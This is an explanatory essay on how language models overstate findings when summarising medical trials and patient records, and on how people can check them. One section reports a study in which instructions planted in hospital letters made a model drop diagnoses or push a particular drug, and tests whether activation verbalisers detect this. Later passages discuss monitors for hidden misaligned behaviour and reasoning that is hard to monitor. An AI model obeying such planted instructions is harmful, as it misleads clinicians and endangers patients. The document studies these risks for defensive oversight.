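Few readers of medical research see a formal evidence grade. Most use the wording of a summary to judge how certain a finding is, and small changes in wording can mislead them. The trial and summary below are invented.

> Abstract: We randomised 48 women aged 60 to 75 with mild knee osteoarthritis to compound K or placebo for 12 weeks. On a 10-point scale, pain fell by 0.9 points more with compound K (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.7). Compound K may have reduced pain in these women.
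>
> Summary: Compound K reduces pain in people with osteoarthritis and should be considered as a treatment.

| Change | Abstract | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost hedge | "may have reduced" | "reduces" |
| Past tense to present | "reduced" | "reduces" |
| Narrow group to everyone | 48 women aged 60 to 75 with mild knee osteoarthritis | "people with osteoarthritis" |
| Finding to recommendation | a difference of 0.9 points | "should be considered as a treatment" |

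The summary also omits the 12-week limit and the size of the effect, which could be as small as 0.1 points. Under GRADE's conventions, "reduces" without a hedge is for high-certainty evidence, and evidence from 48 people would probably be rated lower.

*meta-pipe* (2026) describes software that drafts systematic reviews and scans the drafts for 12 kinds of overclaiming, including claims that go beyond the study population, recommendations that omit the quality of the evidence, and long-term conclusions drawn from short follow-up.

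### 4,900 summaries compared with their sources

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. Ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary science journals.

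The researchers coded a text as "generalised" if its reported results included at least one of three features:

- a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation

These cover three of the four changes in the invented example. The coding doesn't depend on whether a summary drops hedges, so one that keeps "may" can still count as generalised.

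For all the models combined, the odds that a summary was generalised were twice those for the original abstracts. Results for the 100 medical abstracts varied widely between models. The "accuracy" column gives the results when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Generalised texts out of 100 | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
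| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The paper describes Llama's summaries as 39 times more likely to be generalised than the abstracts. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of generalised texts per restricted text in each group. By count, 89 summaries were generalised, about four and a half times as many as the 20 abstracts that were.

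The paper also counts ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among those that do not, although their totals differ by one summary. Their p-values are 0.047 and 0.064, and neither is below the paper's corrected threshold of 0.025. The advice to prefer Claude therefore has better support for the older versions than for 3.7.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised summary were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the human writers were specialists addressing other specialists. Other human writers, such as university press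 officers, might have generalised more.

### Asking for accuracy made it worse

The accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalised summary by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of such summaries nearly doubled and Llama's rose by only four, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell.

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction backfired, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Another possible explanation is that the prompt changed the length of the summaries. A text counts as generalised if it contains even one broad sentence, so a longer, more detailed summary has more chances to include one. The prompt also didn't mention scope, so a model could follow the instruction and still write a sentence that was true but too broad.

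Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, worked better. A temperature of zero cut the odds by 76% compared with 0.7. Users of chat websites usually cannot change this setting.

### How serious are these changes?

Some changes counted as overgeneralisation are minor. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently after reading the second version.

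A trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omits the doses, the 26-week limit and the comparison with placebo, and it adds a general claim of safety.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that many of the coded changes are mild compared with what researchers write in their own discussion sections, where readers expect them to interpret and extend their findings. This is a fair objection to treating every change of tense as an error, but it is weaker for summaries of trials, because someone who asks for a summary has not asked for the model's interpretation.

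The high baseline in other fields supports part of the objection. Of the 100 abstracts from science journals, 88 were already generalised, compared with 20 from medical journals, which tend to report results in the past tense. Medical abstracts therefore leave a model much more room to broaden their claims.

### Do newer models still do this?

Newer models have replaced the ten in that study. Two later studies tested some of them on related tasks, without repeating the summary experiment.

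In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate research conclusions. Each of the 18 conclusions had a generic version, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events," a past-tense version and a hedged version. Laypeople rated the generic versions as more credible and more broadly applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

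This result suggests that generics are risky because a scientist may write one with a narrow meaning in mind and a lay reader will probably take it more broadly. The models gave ratings and did not write summaries, so the result does not show how often they overgeneralise when they write. The 100 sets of model ratings also came from repeated runs of two systems, so they are much less varied than ratings from 100 people.

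The second study, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), asked leading models from late 2026 whether anyone had already studied a research question, then checked how they described the papers they cited. On 40 questions from newly accepted computer science papers, the models claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or came very close. Independent checks found that 34 of these claims were wrong, because the paper differed from the question in several important ways.

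When the same models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. So these models can often detect an overstatement they have just written. Part of the improvement may come from the additional text, since the separate check included a paper's full text when it was available.

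### Some of the overstatement is already in the abstract

Many summarising tools use only abstracts. *Trial Files*, a newsletter for hospital doctors, uses a model to summarise the abstracts of trials from five major journals (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026). Even a faithful summary repeats the abstract's errors and omissions.

Abstracts leave out a great deal. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues, 2026) scored the abstracts of 651 surgical trials for completeness, using a list based on the reporting guidelines for trials. The average score was 9.06 out of 25.

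Abstracts may also sound more certain than the rest of the article. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave about 14,000 full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model identified each article's main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the eight journals, including one on healthcare, the discussion had the lowest average rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

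Thelwall concludes that a model limited to abstracts may become overconfident. The experiment tests this only indirectly, because the model could see the whole article when it rated each section and never had to form a view from the abstract alone. All the articles came from one publisher, and no person checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how a model interprets the text. That argument works for predicting what a model will pass on, but showing that the abstracts overstate their findings would require an independent judgement.

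The result is compatible with Grawitch, because a paper can state a narrow finding with great confidence in its abstract and cautiously extend it to new settings in its discussion.

*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* tested partial reading more directly by asking models whether each of 250 cancer trials had a positive result. The models did well when they saw only the abstract's conclusions, but slightly better when they also saw the methods and results. The F1 score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 0.93 to 0.98, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.89 to 0.94. (The F1 score combines missed positives and false positives, and 1 is perfect.)

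### When the abstract favours the treatment

Researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In one survey of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, about 60% of the abstracts contained spin.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how spin affects 22 models, all now old. It used 30 favourably worded abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main measure. An earlier research team had rewritten each abstract without the spin. One abstract's conclusion originally described a treatment as "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the team changed this to say that it "was not more effective".

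Each model rated the treatment's likely benefit to patients from 0 to 10. On average, the ratings were 3.38 points higher after the models read the spun version. Among clinicians and researchers in the earlier study, the difference was only 0.71 points.

| How the model rated the abstract | Extra benefit attributed to the spun version |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 3.38 |
| With the model's own label, "spin" or "no spin" | 2.59 |
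| With the correct label | 1.94 |
| Detecting spin first, then rating, in one prompt | 1.14 |
| Human experts, ordinary question | 0.71 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but models that detected spin well were still more influenced by it than the experts were.

The 3.38-point gap reflects more than gullibility. The neutral abstracts sometimes contain extra unfavourable results, such as death rates, that should lower a reader's rating of the treatment. A model may also be reacting strongly to the blunt sentence "was not more effective", which would widen the gap further. The best prompt may work partly by making models more sceptical of everything. With that prompt, GPT-4o mini's ratings for one abstract fell from 7 to 4 for the spun version and from 3 to 2 for the neutral one.

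The spin carried over into summaries for patients. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three models then rated the benefit each summary described. Summaries of spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than summaries of unspun ones. No patients took part, and the three rating models were susceptible to spin, so the effect on readers is unknown.

The researchers repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The difference under the ordinary prompt was smaller, at 1.99 points, and giving models their own spin labels no longer helped.

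### Summaries of patient records

A summary of a hospital record can add information, leave it out, or change how certain it is. The best figures on additions come from 200 discharge summaries in which two medical experts marked every statement that the hospital's account of the patient's stay did not support. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026), which used these annotations, reports an average of 1.14 unsupported passages per summary in the 100 written by models and 2.86 in the 100 written by doctors.

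Many of the doctors' unsupported statements may be true, because a doctor who has treated the patient knows things that are missing from the account, such as the patient's usual medicines. A model that saw only the account had no such source, so the comparison does not show that doctors invent more than models do.

Changes in certainty are harder to notice. A doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" in a note knows to keep looking, but one who reads "pneumonia" may go straight to treatment. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) describes such hedges as protection against settling on a diagnosis too early.

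Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how well language models preserve a writer's stated certainty when they summarise or rewrite clinical documents. Software extracted 9,184 findings from 1,200 hospital notes and pathology reports, along with the phrase showing how certain the writer was of each. The phrases fall into five groups, ranging from "no evidence of" through "likely" and "possible" to phrases for conditions that a doctor has only decided to test for. Three models summarised each document for another clinician and also rewrote it for patients. They did each task twice, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to preserve uncertain statements and not add new diagnoses.

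The paper reports how many findings each model kept and what happened to the ones it kept. Multiplying these rates gives the outcomes for 100 findings in Gemini 2.5 Flash's clinician summaries, rounded to whole numbers.

| Fate of 100 findings | Plain request | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 50 | 38 |
| Kept at the same level of certainty | 23 | 39 |
| Made definite | 19 | 15 |
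| Other or unclassified | 8 | 9 |

The other two models did about as well. The models made 43% to 45% of the retained findings definite when rewriting for patients under the plain request, compared with 38% to 42% in the clinician summaries. They made only 1% to 2% of retained findings less certain than the source.

The instruction to preserve uncertainty helped, whereas the general request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's study made the summaries worse. The tasks and models differ, but naming the specific error seems to work better than asking for accuracy in general.

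These rates probably overstate the harm. A summary has to leave things out, and the study included no clinician ratings of which omissions mattered. The largest group of findings is conditions the patient does not have, and a clinician would leave out many of those too. The scoring also relies on recognising set phrases. If a model rewrote "possible pneumonia" for a patient as "your doctors are not sure whether you have pneumonia", the software could have missed the hedge and counted the finding as definite. Two authors with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted findings and judged 82% correct.

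Du and colleagues also gave Gemini single snippets and asked it to classify the certainty of a finding, which it did correctly 78% of the time. It did best on findings that were clearly absent and worst on "possible" ones, which it had trouble distinguishing from adjacent levels of certainty. The model therefore recognises most hedges when asked about them but loses many of them when summarising. As with spin, the information is available to the model but has little effect on the summary unless the prompt draws attention to it.

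### Why one confidence figure is not enough

Printing a confidence figure beside each summary may not correct misstated certainty, because such figures are often unreliable even for single answers, and a summary contains many claims.

Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of matching the source. On average, one of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is correct is

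$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Both 95% and 36% would be accurate figures for this summary, since they measure different things. A doctor couldn't tell from either figure which of the 20 claims to check.

A confidence figure for each claim would be better, but readers would still need to know whether it refers to the claim's faithfulness to its source or to how well research supports it, since a claim can have one without the other.

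| Claim in the summary | Faithful to the source? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "In a 12-week trial of 48 women, compound K may have reduced knee pain." | Yes | Weak |
| "Compound K reduces pain in people with osteoarthritis." | No | Weak |
| "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks," in a summary of a trial that measured only cholesterol | No | Strong |

If a model is 99% sure that the first sentence matches the abstract, a reader who sees "99%" beside that sentence might conclude that compound K almost certainly works. A summary can also match an abstract exactly and still overstate the evidence, if the abstract itself contains spin.

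The studies in this section mostly measure whether summaries are faithful to their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original texts and did not assess whether the claims in those texts were justified. Du and colleagues did the same with patient records.

A summary can most easily match both its source and the strength of the evidence when the source states how certain the evidence is. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* explains that Cochrane's summaries for the public do this with set wording much like GRADE's, such as "it is unclear if" for very low certainty. A model that keeps this wording also keeps the evidence rating. The abstract of a single trial usually has no such rating, because GRADE applies to all the relevant studies taken together.

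### Reverse Probing: checking a summary word by word

Xiao and colleagues developed a method called Reverse Probing that gives each token in a summary an uncertainty score. It takes a finished summary, written by a doctor or another model, and feeds it through an unchanged language model to see how that model responds to each token. Most other methods of estimating uncertainty have the model write new text.

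The model processes the summary twice, once after reading the account of the hospital stay and once without it. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The method compares the two probabilities:

$$\text{PMI} = \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{record, earlier text}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{earlier text})$$

One record in the data describes a patient with double vision. Say the model gives the word "double" in the summary a probability of 0.40 with the record and 0.02 without it. The difference is log 20, or about 3, so the record strongly supports the word. The same summary mentions metoprolol, a heart drug that the experts marked as unsupported. If its probability is 0.01 both times, the difference is zero, which suggests that the word did not come from the record. (The probabilities are invented.)

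This comparison is one of up to 454 measurements per token for the smaller models and 886 for the larger ones. Others describe the activations at different layers, the model's attention to the record, the scores of neighbouring tokens, and whether a word is a medical term. A classifier then learns from the experts' annotations which combinations of measurements indicate unsupported text.

Unsupported tokens are rare, so the most useful measure is average precision, the share of flags that are correct, averaged across all cut-offs. Flagging tokens at random gives a score equal to the proportion of tokens that are unsupported. Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, had the best results on both sets of summaries.

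| Mistral-7B | Doctors' summaries | Models' summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported tokens | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Average precision, Reverse Probing | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Average precision, best competing method | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The lead is very large for summaries written by doctors and modest for those written by models, the ones a hospital would most want to check. An average precision of 0.31 is about 15 times better than random flagging, but at many cut-offs most flags would still be false alarms. With the 70-billion-parameter models, the lead on model-written summaries almost disappeared (0.19 against 0.18 for one and 0.21 against 0.17 for the other).

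The comparison was uneven because Reverse Probing learned from the experts' labels, while the eight competing methods did not. It also lacked a text-only baseline, and a simple classifier might learn that drug names and appointment times are often unsupported in discharge summaries. A test portion of 20 model-written summaries contains only about 23 unsupported passages.

The method processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes on one high-end processor, while methods that generate repeated samples took seven to eight hours.

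The method also relies less on the model's internals than its name suggests. The most consistently useful measurement was how much the record changed the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens, and those scores are part of the output. Activations from inner layers mattered most with a simpler, linear classifier. Since the model is reading someone else's text, a high score from the method does not show that the summary's author, human or machine, doubted the passage.

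Reverse Probing detects words in a patient summary that the record does not support, so it would miss two of the most common problems in these summaries. An omitted finding leaves no word to flag. If a summary turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the remaining word appears in the record and would probably look well supported.

### Do a model's hedging words mean anything consistent?

Writers can mark how certain each claim is with words such as "probably" and "may". If a model always used each word for the same level of confidence, readers could learn what that level was, even if it differed from what a person would mean by the word.

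*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence a model wrote, the researchers sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, they recorded the model's confidence as 0.8. They then averaged the confidence of all the sentences containing a given hedge. "Internal confidence" in this study therefore means agreement between repeated answers, and the researchers did not read any activations.

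Within one set of questions, the model's average confidence for a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge fairly well, with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16. When the researchers applied the averages to a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had learned how much confidence "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could misjudge it badly on another.

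The order of the hedges appeared more stable, mostly because the ranking also included sentences without a hedge. With those sentences included, the ranking of expressions from most to least confident had an average correlation between sets of questions of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without them, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27.

Larger models used hedges more consistently across tasks, but their confidence differed less from one hedge to another, so the choice of hedge carried less information about how confident they were. Prompts telling the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty narrowed these differences further.

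In these experiments, models answered questions, so a hedge could only reflect the model's own uncertainty. In a summary, "may reduce" could come from the trial report, the GRADE convention for low-certainty evidence, or the model's usual phrasing, and a reader cannot tell which without opening the source.

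## How can people oversee models that summarise evidence?

A reader can check a summary by opening the source, asking the model about what it wrote, or looking up a published rating of the evidence. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also read its activations. These four checks catch different errors and take very different amounts of effort.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost | Who can run it |
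| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model again | Claims that go beyond their source | Errors the model makes every time | One more request per claim | Any user |
| Reading activations | Tampering, some likely errors | Errors that no one has trained or tested the method on | Very little for a probe, a great deal for a verbaliser | The developer, or anyone running an open-weight model |
| Comparing the text with its source | Added facts, lost hedges, omissions | Overstatement already in the source | Minutes of a person's time | Anyone with the source |
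| Comparing the text with a published evidence rating | Overstated certainty | Questions that no one has rated, or rated recently | Finding the rating | Anyone |

Users can check a model's summary by pasting one sentence of it next to the passage it rests on and asking the model whether the sentence goes further than the passage. This works better than asking how sure the model is, because the number it states often reflects how firmly it will stick to its answer. In Zyskind's study, leading models did a similar check and caught most of their own wrong claims about cited papers when they checked each paper separately. The method also works with closed models. It helps less if someone has tampered with the source, because the model then rereads the same tampered text.

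### A verbaliser and 50 tampered letters

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested whether activations reveal tampering that a summary hides. They used an activation verbaliser, a second language model that describes activations in ordinary words. Its developers train it together with another model, which has to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A description earns a high reward if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, but the training never directly checks whether the description is true.

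The researchers had Gemma 3 27B summarise 50 hospital discharge letters. In the tampered versions, planted instructions made the model leave out the diagnoses and write a short, reassuring paragraph. The verbaliser then described the activations at every token of the summary. A judge, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, read either these descriptions or the summary, but never the letter, and decided whether there had been tampering.

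The judge flagged 49 of the 50 tampered cases using the descriptions and 2 using the summaries. On the untampered letters, it raised one false alarm using the descriptions and none using the summaries.

In a second task, the model had to recommend treatment for high blood pressure, and the planted instructions made it favour particular drugs, including nifedipine. Hauke and colleagues planted the instructions in two ways and also ran both tasks on 19 medical images. Each cell in the table below gives the number of cases flagged, first for one way of planting the instructions and then for the other.

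| Effect of the planted instructions | Cases | Flagged from descriptions | Flagged from the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses removed, letters | 50 | 49 and 45 | 2 and 1 |
| Diagnoses removed, images | 19 | 18 and 15 | 4 and 6 |
| Drug promoted, letters | 50 | 39 and 7 | 12 and 0 |
| Drug promoted, images | 19 | 18 and 15 | 10 and 4 |

The verbaliser mostly missed the most reliable attack, scoring 7 out of 50, its worst and most worrying result. Under that attack, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers, which it never did without the planted instructions, and the answers read like ordinary medical advice.

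A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, using only the letters, gave the same split. For the two ways of planting the instructions, the judge flagged 49 and 50 of the 50 cases with missing diagnoses, but only 17 and 6 of the 50 with a promoted drug. The false-alarm rate on untampered letters in the drug task was also 6 out of 50, so the check was useless there for one of the two ways.

### How much of this comes from inside the model?

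The difference between 49 and 2 is large, but a hospital would rarely face that choice. The judge that caught only 2 cases read the summaries without the letters, and anyone with both would probably notice the missing diagnoses at once. The researchers had a good reason to hide the letters, since a judge that reads planted instructions might follow them. A doctor wouldn't follow them, and neither would simple software that checks whether each diagnosis in the letter appears in the summary, but the study didn't test doctors or such software.

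Hauke and colleagues also acknowledge that a verbaliser may draw on its own knowledge instead of reading the activations. It is a capable language model, and it receives activations from the tokens of the answer itself. If those tokens form a bland reassurance, the verbaliser could describe one without detecting any instruction behind it. The untampered letters are only a partial control for this, because their summaries are quite different. A better control would feed the model the untampered letter followed by the reassuring summary, as though the model had written it, and test whether the judge still flagged a problem.

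The results for the promoted drug are mixed. With letters, detection fell to 7 out of 50 when the answers looked ordinary, as we would expect if the verbaliser were mostly responding to the answer's wording. With images, the answers in the matching condition also never mentioned an instruction, but the judge flagged 15 of 19 from the descriptions and only 4 from the answers. So the descriptions probably contain something the answers lack, at least some of the time.

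The samples are small, so even with 18 of 19 images flagged, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 75% to 99%. The judge's instructions also listed the general kinds of tampering to look for, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to evade the verbaliser.

Two physicians read 234 of the answers under the same instructions as the judge. They flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses, which supports the main result. But for drugs promoted through images, they flagged 87% and 74% of the answers on average, compared with the judge's 53% and 21% from the same text. The physicians' rates were close to the 95% and 79% flagged from the verbaliser's descriptions. Hauke and colleagues attribute the physicians' low chance-corrected agreement with the judge (0.36 and 0.26) to the rarity of flagged answers, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians'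 agreement with each other on the same answers was 0.78. The judge seems to have missed things that an alert doctor would notice. However, these physicians knew they were looking for tampering, and a doctor on a ward would not.

Verbalising also takes a lot of computation. If the description of each token runs to 200 tokens, checking a 400-token summary means generating 80,000 tokens and then having a judge read them. A linear classifier needs only a single pass. Hauke and colleagues cite one, PIShield, that detects planted instructions with average false-alarm and miss rates of 0.5% and 1.4%, though on different data. However, a person can read what the verbaliser found, and covering a new kind of attack may take only another sentence in the judge's instructions.

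All of this concerns deliberate tampering. Whether a verbaliser would notice a model turning "may reduce" into "reduces" for no particular reason is unknown.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 summaries, of which 10 have been altered, with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On average, the check flags 9.8 of the altered summaries and about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

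$$\frac{0.98 \times 10}{0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9.8}{209.6} \approx 0.047$$

or about 5%.

Even with this many false alarms, flagging cuts the reading time from more than 800 hours for all 10,000 summaries to about 17 hours for the 210 flagged ones, at five minutes each. But staff who see twenty false alarms for every real one may stop reading carefully.

The 5% is also very uncertain, because the 2% false-alarm rate in the study of discharge letters is based on one false alarm in 50. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 10.5%, which would put the share of alarms that are real anywhere from 20% down to 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that a check is that good would take roughly 3,000 sound summaries in a row without an alarm.

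A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose someone compares each flagged summary with its source, using a method that catches 90% of alterations and wrongly flags 5% of sound summaries. About 8.8 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The gain is smaller if both checks tend to fail on the same summaries.

Ordinary overstatement is a different problem because it is common. If 3,000 of the 10,000 summaries overstated their sources, about 95% of the alarms from a check with the same two error rates would be correct. But a check with those error rates is hard to find. Tayebi Arasteh's flag for weak claims, for example, was much less accurate and did no better than a classifier given only the words.

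### Who can read the activations?

Hauke and colleagues could run their test because Gemma and Llama are open-weight and the verbalisers for both are public. A hospital that runs one of these models itself could do the same, given the hardware and staff, but it couldn't run a probe or a verbaliser on a closed model that it buys access to.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe a tension in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers often justify the field by the risks of the most powerful models, but most of its methods need access that the owners of those models don't give.

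The developers do have that access, and at least one uses it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, because detection on Gemma in the verbaliser study ranged from 14% to 98% depending on the attack.

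This work is somewhat urgent because a model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what it does. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As for the alternatives, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

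A developer's monitor may not catch the errors that matter to a hospital. Lindsey's team is looking for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. A monitor designed for that is unlikely to flag a summary that drops the word "may". Before relying on such a monitor, a hospital would need to know which errors it has been tested on, how often it misses them or raises false alarms on clinical text, and whether anyone would pass the alarms on to the hospital.

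A hospital can partly get around the problem by running Reverse Probing on an open-weight model to look for unsupported words in a closed model's summary. Otherwise, customers of closed models depend on the developer or on checks of the text.

### Doctors accept plausible errors

A person usually makes the final check of the text, and people are not very good at this. Hauke and colleagues cite a test of 31 language models on 100 real consultation cases, in which up to 22% of cases had the potential for severe harm. Because the models are mostly right and their advice sounds plausible, clinicians tend to accept it and miss the errors, which psychologists call automation bias.

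The clearest measurements come from older studies of medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists did so about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and the most experienced 45%.

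Explaining a model's output may not protect clinicians from its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, which should have exposed the bias, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than when unaided. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

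Neither study involved language models or summaries of research. I expect overstated evidence to be harder to notice than a wrong reading of a mammogram, where the doctor has the image in view. Someone who reads "compound K reduces pain" in a summary would have to open the trial to see that the claim is overstated.

### What a reviewer needs beside each claim

People oversee models better when the task is narrow and the source is in front of them. Gartlehner and colleagues, quoted in Cochrane training slides, compared two ways to extract data from study reports for a review. Pairs of people extracted data incorrectly 11.0% of the time. A person working with Claude did so 9.0% of the time and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.7% and 2.5% respectively. It is easier to check a copied number than a judgement about how certain a finding is, so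 these results probably overstate how well people would oversee such judgements.

A reviewer checking a claim about evidence needs enough information beside it to see an overstatement without searching. The invented summary of compound K included the claim that the compound "reduces pain in people with osteoarthritis". A useful display would put the following next to that claim.

| Item | Entry for this claim |
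| --- | --- |
| Passage it rests on | "Compound K may have reduced pain in these women." |
| People and duration | 48 women aged 60 to 75 with mild knee osteoarthritis, 12 weeks |
| Size of the effect | 0.9 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.7) |
| What the model read | The abstract only |
| Published certainty rating | None found |
| Meaning of any confidence figure | Chance that the claim matches the abstract |

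When the software finds no grade from a panel, it is worth printing "None found". If the software supplies its own grade instead, a reader may mistake it for a panel's judgement.

A display like this can't show what a summary leaves out, because an omitted result has no summary sentence to appear next to. To spot omissions, the reviewer needs a list of the source's main outcomes, including harms, with those missing from the summary marked.

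A hospital can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the claims they check. Suppose it plants 40, and the reviewers find 24 of them, or 60%, along with 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably around 50, and the reviewers missed 20. This estimate of missed errors is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the genuine ones.

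### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover their accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

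These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. A tool that only summarises published research for reviewers probably falls into neither group, but one that advises on the treatment of individual patients may well count as a medical device.

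In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software may analyse patient records, published studies and guidelines, but not medical images or signals. It must support a health professional rather than advise patients directly. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions, relaxing its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

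The condition about independent review essentially writes a text check into law. Doctors can review the study behind a sentence, though not the computation that produced it. The mammography results give reason to doubt that they will.

The most specific guidance comes from organisations that produce evidence reviews. In a joint position statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, Flemyng et al. (2025) hold a review's authors responsible for its content and for the decision to use AI. They call for human oversight and ask authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as GRADE ratings, summaries of the overall strength of evidence, and plain-language summaries. Help with spelling and grammar generally needs no declaration. Authors should report the tool's version, what they used it for, the evidence that it works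 and its limitations, and they may need to pilot it on their own material first.

That last point matters because performance on one kind of review may not carry over to another. According to slides the National Academies published on the underlying recommendations, developers should also test prompts on data they didn't use to write them and check whether a model's responses are stable.

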